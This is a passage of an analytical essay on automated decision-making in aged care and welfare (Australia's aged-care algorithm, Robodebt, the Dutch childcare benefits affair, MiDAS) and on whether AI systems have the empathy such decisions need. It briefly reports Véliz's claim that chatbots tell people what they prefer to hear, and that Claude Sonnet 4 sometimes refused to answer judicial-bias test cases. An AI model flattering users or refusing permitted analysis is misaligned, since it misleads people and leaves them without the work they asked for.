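The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and equitably. This argument is serious because if two assessors would place the same man at different levels, his care depends on which one he gets, and the clients of generous assessors receive more than their share. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has said that the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly, and Healthed accepts that this may well be true. Whether the new system does better depends on error rates before and after the change, which the Ombudsman did not measure.

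The formula also does not fully guarantee consistent results. It gives the same result for the same answers, but assessors collect those answers in different ways, some in a living room and some over the phone, and the department had not checked that all the assessors were qualified. Assessors who can no longer change the result may also be tempted to alter the answers, as the American caseworkers did when they inflated children's scores to get foster families more money.

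On accuracy, the department cites its 22,000 trials from 2023 and the more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing revealed that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. Both accounts can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data for building an algorithm, but did not test the finished algorithm on people whose funding depended on it.

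Taylor Fry, a consultancy that the department hired to review the trial data, assessed the data mainly for building a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. It thought it prudent to operate any such system for a period before letting it affect funding directly. It declined to judge whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, because that was outside its brief. Some of the data were also sparse. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, at most about 660 people, completed the depression scale, probably because few met the criteria for using it. Assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

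A better test would follow people after their assessments to see what care they needed and whether it kept them well. The Hindustan Times article found no public evidence of such a study. Instead, experts had used people's answers to estimate how much support those people would need. According to the article, each of the 11 scales also has an error rate, and these errors compound. They might instead partly cancel out, since one scale can be too high while another is too low. For someone close to the boundary between two levels, though, even a small net error can cost thousands of dollars a year.

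### Proposals to restore human judgement

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, has put forward a private member's bill to restore assessors' power to override the tool's result. According to HelloCare (2026), assessors could change a result if, in their clinical judgement, it was inaccurate. The bill would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

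A Senate committee has also recommended changing the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The recommendation was one of 19 in the committee's interim report on Support at Home.

The government prefers to keep the algorithm's result and send difficult cases elsewhere. In July 2026 it announced that assessors could refer results they think are wrong to the department, but Anderson doubted that this would be enough. The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of both the funding and the priority algorithms should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

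Referring a case to a central team keeps more control over spending than letting assessors override the result, and the team may treat similar cases more alike than thousands of assessors would. But the team decides from a file, while the assessor has talked to the person. What she knows will affect the outcome only if she has time to write it down and the team accepts it. Time is already short. According to ANAO, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days.

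### How much of the loss is empathy

The new rules don't prevent assessors from understanding the people they interview. Assessors still choose the follow-up questions and help draw up a support plan for spending the budget. But in November 2025 they lost authority over the size of that budget, so a warmer assessor with no more power would not change the outcome for the mother with the neurological disease.

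Without a count of complaints by cause, it is only possible to estimate roughly how many stem from a loss of empathy, but the loss of clinical judgement probably explains more of the best-known cases. The mother needed somebody who knew how fast her disease was likely to advance. An assessor could have known that without feeling anything for her, and might have missed it despite caring about her if the disease was unfamiliar. The same is true of the brain-tumour patient, whose partner's complaint depends on what physiotherapy does for balance and muscle strength.

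Poor transparency is a separate problem that letting assessors override the tool would not fix, because an assessor can also change a level without giving a usable reason. If a family can see that the tool recorded their father as able to shower alone, they can challenge the entry whether or not anyone sympathises with them. The Ombudsman's finding on public explanations would therefore still stand if the law allowed overrides.

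HeadTopics reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. If total spending stays the same, assessors who raise some people's levels will make others wait longer. But a fixed budget may not fully explain the wait. A member of Parliament said the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, and Rae blamed the limited capacity of care providers. Letting empathetic assessors override the tool would not give providers more staff.

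Empathy matters most where an accurate score leaves out something important to the person. Suppose a widow would rather have a lift to church than a cleaner. An assessor who understands this can include the lift in her support plan, within the budget. But if she also needs the cleaner, and church is the only place where she sees anyone, the assessor may be convinced that she needs more money and be unable to give it to her.

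The proposed reforms differ in how they would treat this widow. Anderson's recommendation gives two grounds for substituting a decision. The second, the person's best interests, is an open standard, so her isolation could count in its own right. Ruston's bill, as HelloCare describes it, depends on clinical judgement, so an assessor could respond to a fast-moving disease but would have to present the widow's loneliness as a clinical problem before raising the level.

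## How officials forgive mistakes and make exceptions

The Ombudsman's main recommendation on aged care, a power to replace a formula's result when it is wrong for a particular person, rests on what Aristotle called equity. In Book 5 of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, he defines it as "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality". Legislators have to write in general terms, so even a good rule will give the wrong answer in some unforeseen cases. Someone then has to correct it by deciding as the legislators would have decided if they had known. Aristotle compares equity to a builder's soft ruler, which bends to the shape of each stone.

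### Equity and mercy

The three-month deadline for the carer's allowance presumably exists so that the agency can check the facts while the evidence is fresh. The woman claimed late because her mother was dying, and accepting her claim would not defeat that purpose if the hospital can confirm the dates. Even if the law had no exception for good cause, an official could conclude that the legislators would have written one for her if they had thought of it. On Aristotle's view, refusing her would be unjust even though the official had followed the text exactly.

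Suppose a man claims a benefit five weeks late because he forgot. He had two reminders, and nothing stopped him from replying. The deadline was meant for cases like his. An official who pays him anyway, because he is poor and she feels sorry for him, shows him mercy. He can ask for it, but he has no grounds for complaint if she refuses.

The difference matters to other claimants. If the woman has a right to an exception, so does the next person whose parent is dying, and a tribunal can order the agency to pay. Mercy creates no such right, but an official who excuses one forgetful man and refuses another may struggle to explain why.

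Equity and mercy also call for different abilities. Cognitive empathy can help an official notice that a case falls outside the purpose of a rule, while mercy usually starts from compassion. Aristotle separated the two less sharply, since he also called people equitable if they take less than the law would give them. A landlord who lets a tenant off a month's rent is equitable in this sense. But a caseworker who waives a debt gives up public money, so besides a generous character she needs legal authority, which a hardship clause can provide.

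Ranchordás discusses an equitable exception in the United States Supreme Court case *Henderson v. Shinseki* (2011). A mentally ill veteran of the Korean War had missed a 120-day deadline for court review by 15 days. The justices held unanimously that courts need not enforce the deadline rigidly. They based their reasoning on the purpose of the scheme, which requires the veterans' department to help claimants gather evidence and give them the benefit of any doubt. Sympathy may have helped the justices see the problem, but their argument would be equally sound if they had felt none.

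### Ranchordás on forgiving mistakes

Ranchordás writes that people make mistakes on tax returns and benefit forms because the language is difficult, the requirements are complicated and the deadlines are short. People who are ill, very poor, old or unable to read well make more of them. Before automation, she argues, frontline officials sometimes showed these people empathy and overlooked a first mistake. A digital system often applies the law without regard to circumstances and may treat an oversight as a sign of fraud, which does the most harm to the people most likely to make mistakes.

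The historical part of this argument is the hardest to assess, because Ranchordás does not measure how often officials forgave mistakes, or whose. Her own word is "occasional", and she concedes that human decision-makers can be inflexible and unwilling to listen. If forgiveness was rare, or went mainly to people whom officials liked, automation took away less than she suggests.

Ranchordás's proposals do not depend on officials having been kinder in the past. She wants agencies, before any decision, to ask whether a service should be automated at all, to keep offline alternatives for people who cannot use a website, and to offer more than an automated email when somebody's life may change. She also wants them to design systems in which mistakes are harder to make. In Estonia, the law forbids public institutions from asking for information that the state's main data system already holds. The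 state offers new parents the benefits they are due, and they only have to confirm, so they cannot miss an application deadline. Ranchordás warns that larger and more diverse countries could not easily copy the Estonian system.

She wants authorities to have a duty, after making a decision, to forgive excusable mistakes in exceptional circumstances, such as severe illness or extreme poverty. An agency might accept a late appeal, allow more time for evidence or hold another hearing. It might also have to prove that its automated system's findings are correct, instead of leaving the claimant to disprove them. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website on legal scholarship, interprets this as requiring authorities to distinguish small administrative errors from serious violations.

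Ranchordás finds the beginnings of such a duty in two countries. In 2020 the Dutch Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with public authorities, accepted that special circumstances can sometimes excuse a missed deadline. In that case, the notice had appeared online under an inconspicuous tab called "Other Information". France had gone further in 2018 by giving citizens a legal right to make a mistake once. Ranchordás notes that little is known abroad about how the French authorities apply this right, and that it may promise too much.

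These measures depend on empathy to very different degrees. An extra hearing is useless unless the official listens, but a rule that puts the burden of proof on the agency works even if the official is indifferent. The French right legally entitles claimants to have a first mistake excused, which once depended on the official's mercy.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Ranchordás's main example is the Dutch childcare allowance. By her account, the tax authorities wrongly labelled 26,000 families as fraudsters between 2011 and 2021. Elsewhere she gives the figure as more than 20,000. She relies heavily on *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee of inquiry's report published in December 2020.

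A family's trouble could begin when the authorities' risk-classification model flagged its application as suspicious. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The committee found that this use of nationality was improper and discriminatory, and that it lasted from at least March 2016 to October 2018. More than half of the affected families had immigrant backgrounds. According to Ranchordás, officials trusted the model's results without considering needs such as limited digital skills.

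The demand for repayment ruined people who had come under suspicion. Section 26 of the benefits legislation required people to pay back the whole amount if they had received benefits they should not have had. For example, a hypothetical family might receive an allowance of €9,000 in a year and forget to report a small pay rise that would have reduced it by €300. Correcting the error would cost them €300, but under the strict reading they would owe the full €9,000, with interest.

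More than half of the families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. One mother, whose debt reached €92,000, said she had been unable to work for two years and that bailiffs had tried to take her son's car. Others lost their homes or marriages or went bankrupt. Some lost their parental rights because the authorities thought stress had left them unable to care for their children. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

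The section had no hardship clause, and the committee concluded that the legislation gave officials little or no scope to consider individual circumstances such as innocent administrative errors. But it also criticised the administrative courts for years of "ruthless application" that went beyond what the law prescribed. These criticisms partly conflict, because if the courts were harsher than the law, it must have left some room for leniency that judges and officials did not use. The committee recorded a continuing debate about how much leeway section 26 allowed.

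Later events support the view that the law allowed some leniency. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the rules, although parliament had not changed their wording. Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020. Both changes came too late for families who had spent years paying off debts or trying to prove their innocence.

### How Robodebt invented debts

In the Dutch affair, the authorities applied a harsh rule to small errors. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government often demanded money from people who had made no error. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview in which the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, explained how the scheme worked.

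People on Australian income support report what they earn each fortnight, and the law bases their payment on what they actually earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the yearly pay that employers had declared to the tax office. If the two did not match, it told the claimant to explain the difference online. If the claimant did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the program divided the pay evenly over the period the employer had given. That period was often the entire financial year, even when the person had worked for only part of it.

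The table uses an invented benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar a claimant earns above $100 in that fortnight, until it reaches zero. It compares what four claimants should receive over a year of 26 fortnights with what averaging would allow them.

| Earnings over the year | Correct benefit | Benefit by averaging | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 every fortnight | $10,400 | $10,400 | None |
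| $200 every other fortnight | $12,350 | $13,000 | $650 too much |
| $1,500 every other fortnight | $6,500 | $4,550 | $1,950 too little |
| $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then unemployed and on benefit | $6,500 | $650 | $5,850 too little |

The last claimant earned $26,000 before she lost her job. She correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which she received benefit, so she owes nothing. But the program averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. That is $900 over the limit, so it calculates that her benefit should have been $450 lower, at $50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of $5,850. The department could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to $6,435.

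Averaging is reliable only for people like the first claimant, and there were very few of them. According to Austaxpolicy, which cites Department of Social Services data, fewer than 3 per cent of earners on youth payments had a stable income through the year, compared with about 5 per cent on the unemployment payment Newstart. More than 90 per cent of those with variable incomes were at times over $100 a fortnight above or below their average.

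Officials had good reason to know this. In a summary of the commission's report, the Attorney-General's Department (2023) records that in 2014 the Department of Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. This includes errors of any size, and some may have favoured the claimant, as the second row of the table shows. But such an error rate is very bad for a method of proving that individuals owe money.

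Averaging was sometimes proper. Before Robodebt, officials used it occasionally, usually with the claimant's agreement and when other evidence suggested a regular income. Under Robodebt, an average became sufficient proof of a debt, and the claimant had to disprove the debt.

### The scale of the scheme and the commission's findings

The first stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. After the online system's full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process.

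Many people could not defend themselves. Some had moved and never received the letter. Others had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Employers had closed or were unhelpful. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so a claimant could not see that the program had counted wages she never earned in the months after she lost her job.

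The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. It had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. AIhub puts the scheme's final cost to the government at $565 million. Refunds could not undo the distress. Within months of the launch, the media reported on families receiving debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide.

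Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The next year's proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the commission found that one official had set out to mislead Cabinet. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that they could not prove a debt without other evidence of a steady income.

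The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* gives the total as 56 and reports that the government accepted all of them, at least in principle. In April 2026, an opinion piece in The New Daily complained that nothing had changed on either the framework or the audit body.

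### Could an empathetic caseworker have stopped it?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. This does not prove that such decisions need empathy, because the officials whom Robodebt removed were mainly there to investigate. Each year they had picked out about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the claimant and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide details.

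An official following this procedure would probably have cleared the woman who lost her job. The official would have learned from one phone call when she stopped work, and her employer could have confirmed it. Empathy might have made the call go better, but she didn't need equity or mercy, because she was entitled to every dollar she had received under the ordinary rule. A rules-based program would also have cleared her if it had her accurate fortnightly earnings.

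In 2015, before the online system existed, the department ran a manual version of the scheme. Staff still used the employers' figures to raise debts when claimants did not respond. A kind official might have spoken more gently to someone about a debt they did not owe, but to stop the debt she would have needed the authority to reject the average and the time to find out what the person had really earned. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, checking the first 866,857 discrepancies would have taken 43 years, and the department's savings depended on skipping that work.

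Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had the authority to set aside Robodebt debts, and did so on the ground that an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department followed their directions in the individual cases and otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. Each ruling helped the claimant who had appealed, but the department kept using the method on everyone who had not. An understanding caseworker who could override decisions would have faced the same limit unless her objections could change the program.

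More concern for claimants might have made a greater difference among the people who designed the scheme, who consulted no outside groups with an interest in welfare. Drawing on "behavioural insights", staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. They used this modest cognitive empathy to save the department money at the claimants' expense. The designers lacked compassion, or at least a rule that made them count the harm.

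Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that people need somebody to check the facts, but it gives little support to the claim that good decisions require empathy. The Dutch affair supports that claim better because some families had made a real mistake, and the problem was how much they had to repay. An official who understood how a parent could overlook a small change in income would have had a reason to limit that family's repayment, and a hardship clause would have let her do so lawfully.

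It is less certain that she would have used it. The judges who upheld the harsh decisions were human, and if the committee is right, they could have been more lenient without any change in the law. Within the tax authorities, reports on the allowance concentrated on targets and large numbers more than on how the fight against fraud was affecting families. A supporter of the empathy argument can fairly reply that these judges and officials showed too little empathy, but then being human is no longer enough to qualify someone to decide. A caseworker's kindness at the end of the process also would not have corrected a model that sent her a disproportionate number of foreign parents.

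Ranchordás's American example, Michigan's MiDAS system, allows a rough comparison of decisions made with and without people. The system made about 34,000 false accusations of unemployment fraud. According to figures she cites, 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when nobody had reviewed them, and 44 per cent when a person had taken part. She also cites a lower rate of 85 per cent for 40,195 fully automated cases. On either figure, the error rate was much lower with human involvement, although the reviewed cases may have been different from the start. Reviewers often trusted the system, which had incomplete data and did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. Better data and a required finding of intent would probably have helped them more than greater sympathy for the accused.

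### Writing exceptions in advance

If drafters can foresee the hard cases, they can write the exceptions into the rules, and a program can apply them. The simplest remedy for the Dutch families would have been a rule that people repay only the amount they were not entitled to. That rule would have reduced the invented family's debt from €9,000 to €300 with no exception needed, and a program could do the subtraction without empathy.

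Written exceptions have advantages over a caseworker's goodwill. Claimants can read them, and two people with the same reason get the same answer, whatever the official's mood. Someone who would be embarrassed to ask for mercy can tick a box instead.

The royal commission recommended that when an agency means to exempt a group of people from debt checks, it should document who belongs to the group and, where possible, write the exemption into the software's technical specifications. It also recommended that agencies record circumstances that make it hard for people to respond, and consult advocacy groups about who might be at risk.

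The commission's proposals also show how such exceptions can exist in the law and in the code but never reach the people they were meant for. A program can spare a woman with severe depression only if her file contains the right flag. The commission recommended that flags should never expire automatically, and that staff should contact the person before removing one. It also wanted agencies to record circumstances like hers even for people whose benefits did not require them to look for work.

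Some exceptions depend on facts that a database rarely contains. Under a right like the French one, a program can count earlier mistakes, but the count doesn't show whether the latest one was made in good faith. Other exceptions depend on how serious the circumstances are or how they combine. Poor health, a recent move and a confusing letter might each be a weak excuse for missing a deadline, but together they might be a good one. Drafters could give each circumstance points and set a threshold, but somebody will then fall one point short because the points leave out something relevant. Robodebt's program had some rules to allow for people's varied circumstances, but they did not help because the underlying method was wrong.

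Aristotle's objection goes further, since he held that it is impossible to lay down a law on some matters at all. A longer list of exceptions reduces the number of unforeseen cases, but it is still a set of general rules and can still give the wrong result. It may even make officials less generous, since they may assume that the drafters meant to exclude any reason not on the list. If the list included only "bereavement", for example, they might refuse the woman whose mother was still alive at the deadline.

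For this reason drafters often add a hardship clause after the specific exceptions. Copying the clause into a program is not enough, because "too harsh" is not a fact the program can look up. Someone has to write a test, and a fixed test turns the clause back into a rule, which may be unlawful where a statute requires discretion. A language model could work without a fixed test, but only if it understood what the claimant's letter describes.

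A common compromise is to let the program decide ordinary cases and send claims of hardship to an official. This gives her more time for each difficult case, provided it reaches her. The program can refer cases with a recognisable sign of hardship, such as a flag on the file or a letter that mentions a death. In other cases, claimants have to know that a hardship clause exists and ask for it, which is hardest for the people it is meant to protect. In the 2015 Robodebt pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. A hardship clause that people had to invoke themselves would not have helped most of the others.

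## Whether AI systems have the empathy a decision needs

A language model can apply a hardship clause only if it can understand letters describing circumstances that nobody anticipated. Sceptics often say it cannot, because it lacks empathy. Others reply that chatbots already write more kindly than most officials. Both could be right, because understanding someone's circumstances and writing kindly are different abilities.

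### Recognising, expressing, feeling and deciding

The woman who missed the deadline for carer's allowance wrote one line about her dying mother. A system that reads it might recognise that people at a deathbed leave forms unfinished. It might express concern by opening its letter with condolences. It might feel something of her grief. And it might give her situation proper weight in the decision by counting the interrupted form as evidence of good cause.

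A system can do one of these things without the others. A chatbot that adds condolences whenever a file contains the word "death" expresses concern without recognising why the claim was late. A more capable system might explain the delay correctly and still refuse her claim, because its instructions mention only the number of days.

Something about a claimant should affect the decision only if the law gives it weight. Her mother's illness bears on whether she had good cause, but her charm does not. A system that pays charming claimants more readily is sensitive to people in a way that makes its decisions worse.

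Psychologists have had similar trouble with the word "empathy". The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes a proposal to keep it as an umbrella term but use narrower terms in research claims. These include perspective taking, vicarious affect and compassion, all of which differ from writing a warm sentence. They roughly match cognitive empathy, affective empathy and compassion as defined earlier.

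A critic who argues that AI cannot decide *well* has to show that it fails to recognise claimants' situations or that its decisions do not respond to them properly. If the objection is that AI cannot decide *rightly*, the critic may also insist that a decision-maker must have feelings. Neither objection depends on whether the system expresses concern, though that may affect how a claimant takes the decision.

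### The objection that it is all simulation

In April 2026 the philosopher Carissa Véliz told an audience at Harvard that it is a mistake to call a chatbot empathic. She said it offers "a kind of simulation of empathy", because nobody on the other side of the screen cares about the user (Harvard Gazette, *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring*, 2026). She added that chatbots do not track the truth and will say whatever people prefer.

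If Véliz is right that AI systems are not conscious, they lack affective empathy and compassion. For people who think that only a being that cares may rightly decide, that is enough to rule them out. But it doesn't follow that they will misread a claimant's letter. Her claim that chatbots say what people prefer to hear is a stronger objection to using them as decision-makers, because officials often have to refuse people. Experiments can test that claim, though, because it is about behaviour.

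Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that AI cannot replace human empathy in healthcare. They note that many of the obstacles other researchers discuss are technical, such as how to improve current practice. An obstacle in principle would remain however good the technology became. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) attributes one such obstacle to them and others, namely that in some kinds of care, the patient must perceive that the carer is genuinely motivated to help by feeling and thinking that the patient's well-being matters in itself.

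This argument is strongest where the relationship is part of the treatment. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* cites mental health therapy and long-term treatment for chronic illness, where patients who feel cared for tend to do better. It contrasts these with an AI care assistant, which has to help people but does not have to make them feel truly cared for. Deciding a claim for carer's allowance is closer to the care assistant's work. The woman may never meet whoever decides her claim, and the money will pay her rent whether or not that person cared. A social worker who visits a child for years is in a different position, because the child's trust is part of what the visits achieve.

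Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills judges need to find facts, the legal skills to assess them, and the ability to give reasoned justifications. The point about social skills has some force, though it is partly an objection to deciding anything on paper. A judge may see a witness glance at her husband before each answer and ask him to leave the room. A program that reads the transcript will miss the glance, and so will a human official who reads it.

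A defender of AI can reply that the decision needs only the function of empathy. The caseworker who phoned the woman felt nothing for her, and anyone willing to let him decide cannot reject software just because it feels nothing.

The sceptic's best answer is that feeling makes empathy's function more reliable, because a person who cares will keep looking into a case when the instructions no longer cover it. If so, people and AI systems should differ more in unusual cases than in typical ones. An agency that tests a system only on ordinary files could therefore get excellent results and learn very little about whether feeling matters.

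### Emotion concepts inside Claude

According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported 171 patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that consistently encode emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These patterns follow the emotional tone of a conversation and causally influence what the model writes. The researchers concluded that the model has "functional emotions", but they did not claim that it feels anything.

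*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* compares this finding with how emotions work in living creatures and finds only partial support for the researchers' conclusion. The patterns in Claude are discrete and consistent, whereas the brain activity behind a human emotion varies from one occasion to the next. Emotions also reorganise an animal's attention, motivation and speed of decision, while Claude's representations alter its output without any such reorganisation. They are therefore a poor match for the somatic markers that Damasio's patients lacked.

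The finding weakens the claim that nothing inside a language model corresponds to the emotional words it processes. It may give some support to the claim that such a model can recognise feelings. It does not show that the model has empathy, because what the model represents is the concept of desperation, and a novelist can have a rich concept of desperation without any concern for desperate people.

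A representation can also affect a model's output without affecting its decision in the right way. If a representation of grief becomes active when a model reads the woman's line, it might lead the model to look for an exception, or only to write a gentler refusal. It might even lead the model to pay a claim with no merit because the letter is sad. Researchers could investigate this by strengthening or weakening the representation while keeping the facts of a claim the same, and checking whether the outcome changes.

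### Why a kind reply is not a good decision

The best-known evidence of chatbot empathy is about how empathy is expressed. Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared verified physicians' answers to health questions on Reddit's AskDocs forum with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. As *In praise of empathic AI* recounts, the raters thought ChatGPT's answers were higher in quality and showed a better bedside manner.

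The Harvard Gazette's report on the study describes the raters as patients, but they were licensed health professionals. *In praise of empathic AI*, which is sympathetic to such uses, calls them disinterested third parties and says the next step is to ask the people who receive the replies. A further question is whether those people value a reply less once they know a machine wrote it.

University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* attributes this now familiar finding to doctors working in systems that "prevent humans from being human", and recommends less administration, longer consultations and action on burnout. It also asks for research on missed diagnoses, bad advice and patients' health, because sounding empathic to raters is not the same as helping. An overloaded caseworker would probably also do badly in a similar comparison, partly because of the workload.

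In a benefits office, a well-written reply doesn't show that the decision is right. One system might send the woman a beautiful letter about her mother and refuse the claim, while another sends two blunt lines and pays her for the whole period of care. Raters who saw only the letters would prefer the first system. To judge the decisions, they would need the facts, the legal test and the amount that each system paid.

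Warmth can also mislead claimants. Véliz argues that simulated empathy leads users to think that a chatbot understands them and has their interests at heart. A claimant who believes this may tell an agency's chatbot something she would have wanted to discuss with an adviser first, and the agency may use it to reduce her benefit. Human officials can exploit trust in the same way, but a chatbot can show every claimant the same warmth at no extra cost.

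### Judges, students and GPT-4o on the same appeal

A better way to test whether sympathy affects decisions is to vary only how sympathetic a person seems. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) did this with American federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave the judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, with briefs that the researchers had written around one simple legal issue.

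The researchers created four versions of the case by varying two things. An earlier decision, or precedent, either supported the lower court's ruling or went against it, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic in ways that were legally irrelevant. Each judge saw only one version. If the law drives decisions, the precedent should affect how often judges uphold the ruling, and how sympathetic the defendant is should not.

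The precedent had no detectable effect, although the law professors surveyed had expected it to matter more. The rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the same experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the law and paid little attention to sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not.

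Other experiments make it harder to generalize about human judges. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) had 299 judges from seven countries decide an international criminal appeal and choose a prison sentence. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 American federal judges a case about a car accident.

| Source | Who decided | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
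|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann and Klöhn | 31 US federal judges | None detected | Large |
| *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* | 91 US law students | Strong | Little or none |
| Posner and Saran | GPT-4o | Strong | None found |
| Spamann et al. | 299 judges in seven countries | Barely detectable | Estimated to exceed that of the law |
| Klerman and Spamann | 61 US federal judges | Weak at best | None found |

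With 31 judges and four versions of the case, only about eight judges saw each version, so the size of the sympathy effect is very uncertain. The larger international experiment found an effect in the same direction for war crimes. But sympathy did not sway judges in the car accident case, and a dispute over a crash may be closer to the work of a benefits tribunal than a war crimes appeal is.

### Whether the judges or the model did better

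Posner and Saran see their result as a weakness in GPT-4o. Experienced judges are presumably better at their job than students, so a model that decides like a student probably lacks something. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked the audience at a lecture in April 2026 whether they would want law students to be judges.

A difference between the two groups is not enough to support the argument. Judges' greater experience may have taught them when strict law leads to injustice, but it may also just have made them confident in their first impressions. Spamann and Klöhn chose characteristics with no legal relevance, and the paper on law students equates the effect of sympathy with bias. If two defendants have done the same thing, the less likeable one has a good reason to prefer that GPT-4o decide.

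The judges' written reasons may also help explain the model's behaviour. Posner said that AI learns from the "official story" of the law, the reasoning that judges put in their opinions. If judges respond to a defendant's character but leave this out of their opinions, a model that learns from the opinions will be trained on text that often cites precedent and rarely mentions sympathy. This is plausible, though the experiment did not test it. Posner also doubted that the reasons an AI system gives are what produced its decision, and Spamann and Klöhn's evidence raises the same doubt about federal judges.

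The experiment's main limit for welfare decisions is that sympathy was legally irrelevant in it. A carer's reason for claiming late is legally relevant, because the words "good cause" make her circumstances part of the law, so a model that follows the law strictly should take them into account. GPT-4o's disregard for how sympathetic a defendant was therefore does not show that it would disregard a carer's dying parent.

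A closer experiment would use an open standard and vary how serious the claimant's reason was. Reasonableness is one such standard, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) uses it to study whether AI models track human judgements. The paper also cites early evidence that chatbots share some of the concepts people use in legal decisions. Agreement with ordinary people would be useful evidence for a test such as "good cause", although people can agree on something unfair.

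### What newer models do

Posner and Saran later repeated the comparison with GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, in *Silicon Formalism*. They used the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 judges. According to Lawtee's blog post *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the experiment varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened and whether the law was a rule or a standard. GPT-5's answers were legally correct every time.

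Posner described a similar result in his lecture. Judges who had to decide which place's law governed a dispute reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes. The AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

This suggests that GPT-4o's strict approach was not just a temporary quirk of one model. It does not show that GPT-5 is less sympathetic than judges, since the judges in the car accident experiment showed no sympathy effect. They did, however, follow the law less reliably. The comparison is therefore a reason to use such a model to work out which rule applies, but it provides little evidence of how the model would handle a hard case under a hardship clause.

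Sympathy can sometimes affect a model's output. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested several models for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. The effect was elevated, results varied between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer. The paper found modest gains in fairness on other biases, but concluded that these problems limit any immediate use in court. An agency therefore cannot assume from the Judge AI result that its own model will ignore an irrelevant appeal to sympathy.

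In sentencing, the models' advantage was consistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. This is partly to be expected, because the judges were different people, while a model answering many times is closer to one judge hearing the same case again. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) provides a stronger comparison. It found that people disagreed with one another on a legal task much more than models from different families did, and that the models' answers converged even when the settings and the prompt's wording changed.

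### Ranking homeless households

Language models look far less consistent in work closer to a caseworker's. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about who should get scarce housing help in St. Louis, with one experiment on small comparisons and another on whole waiting lists.

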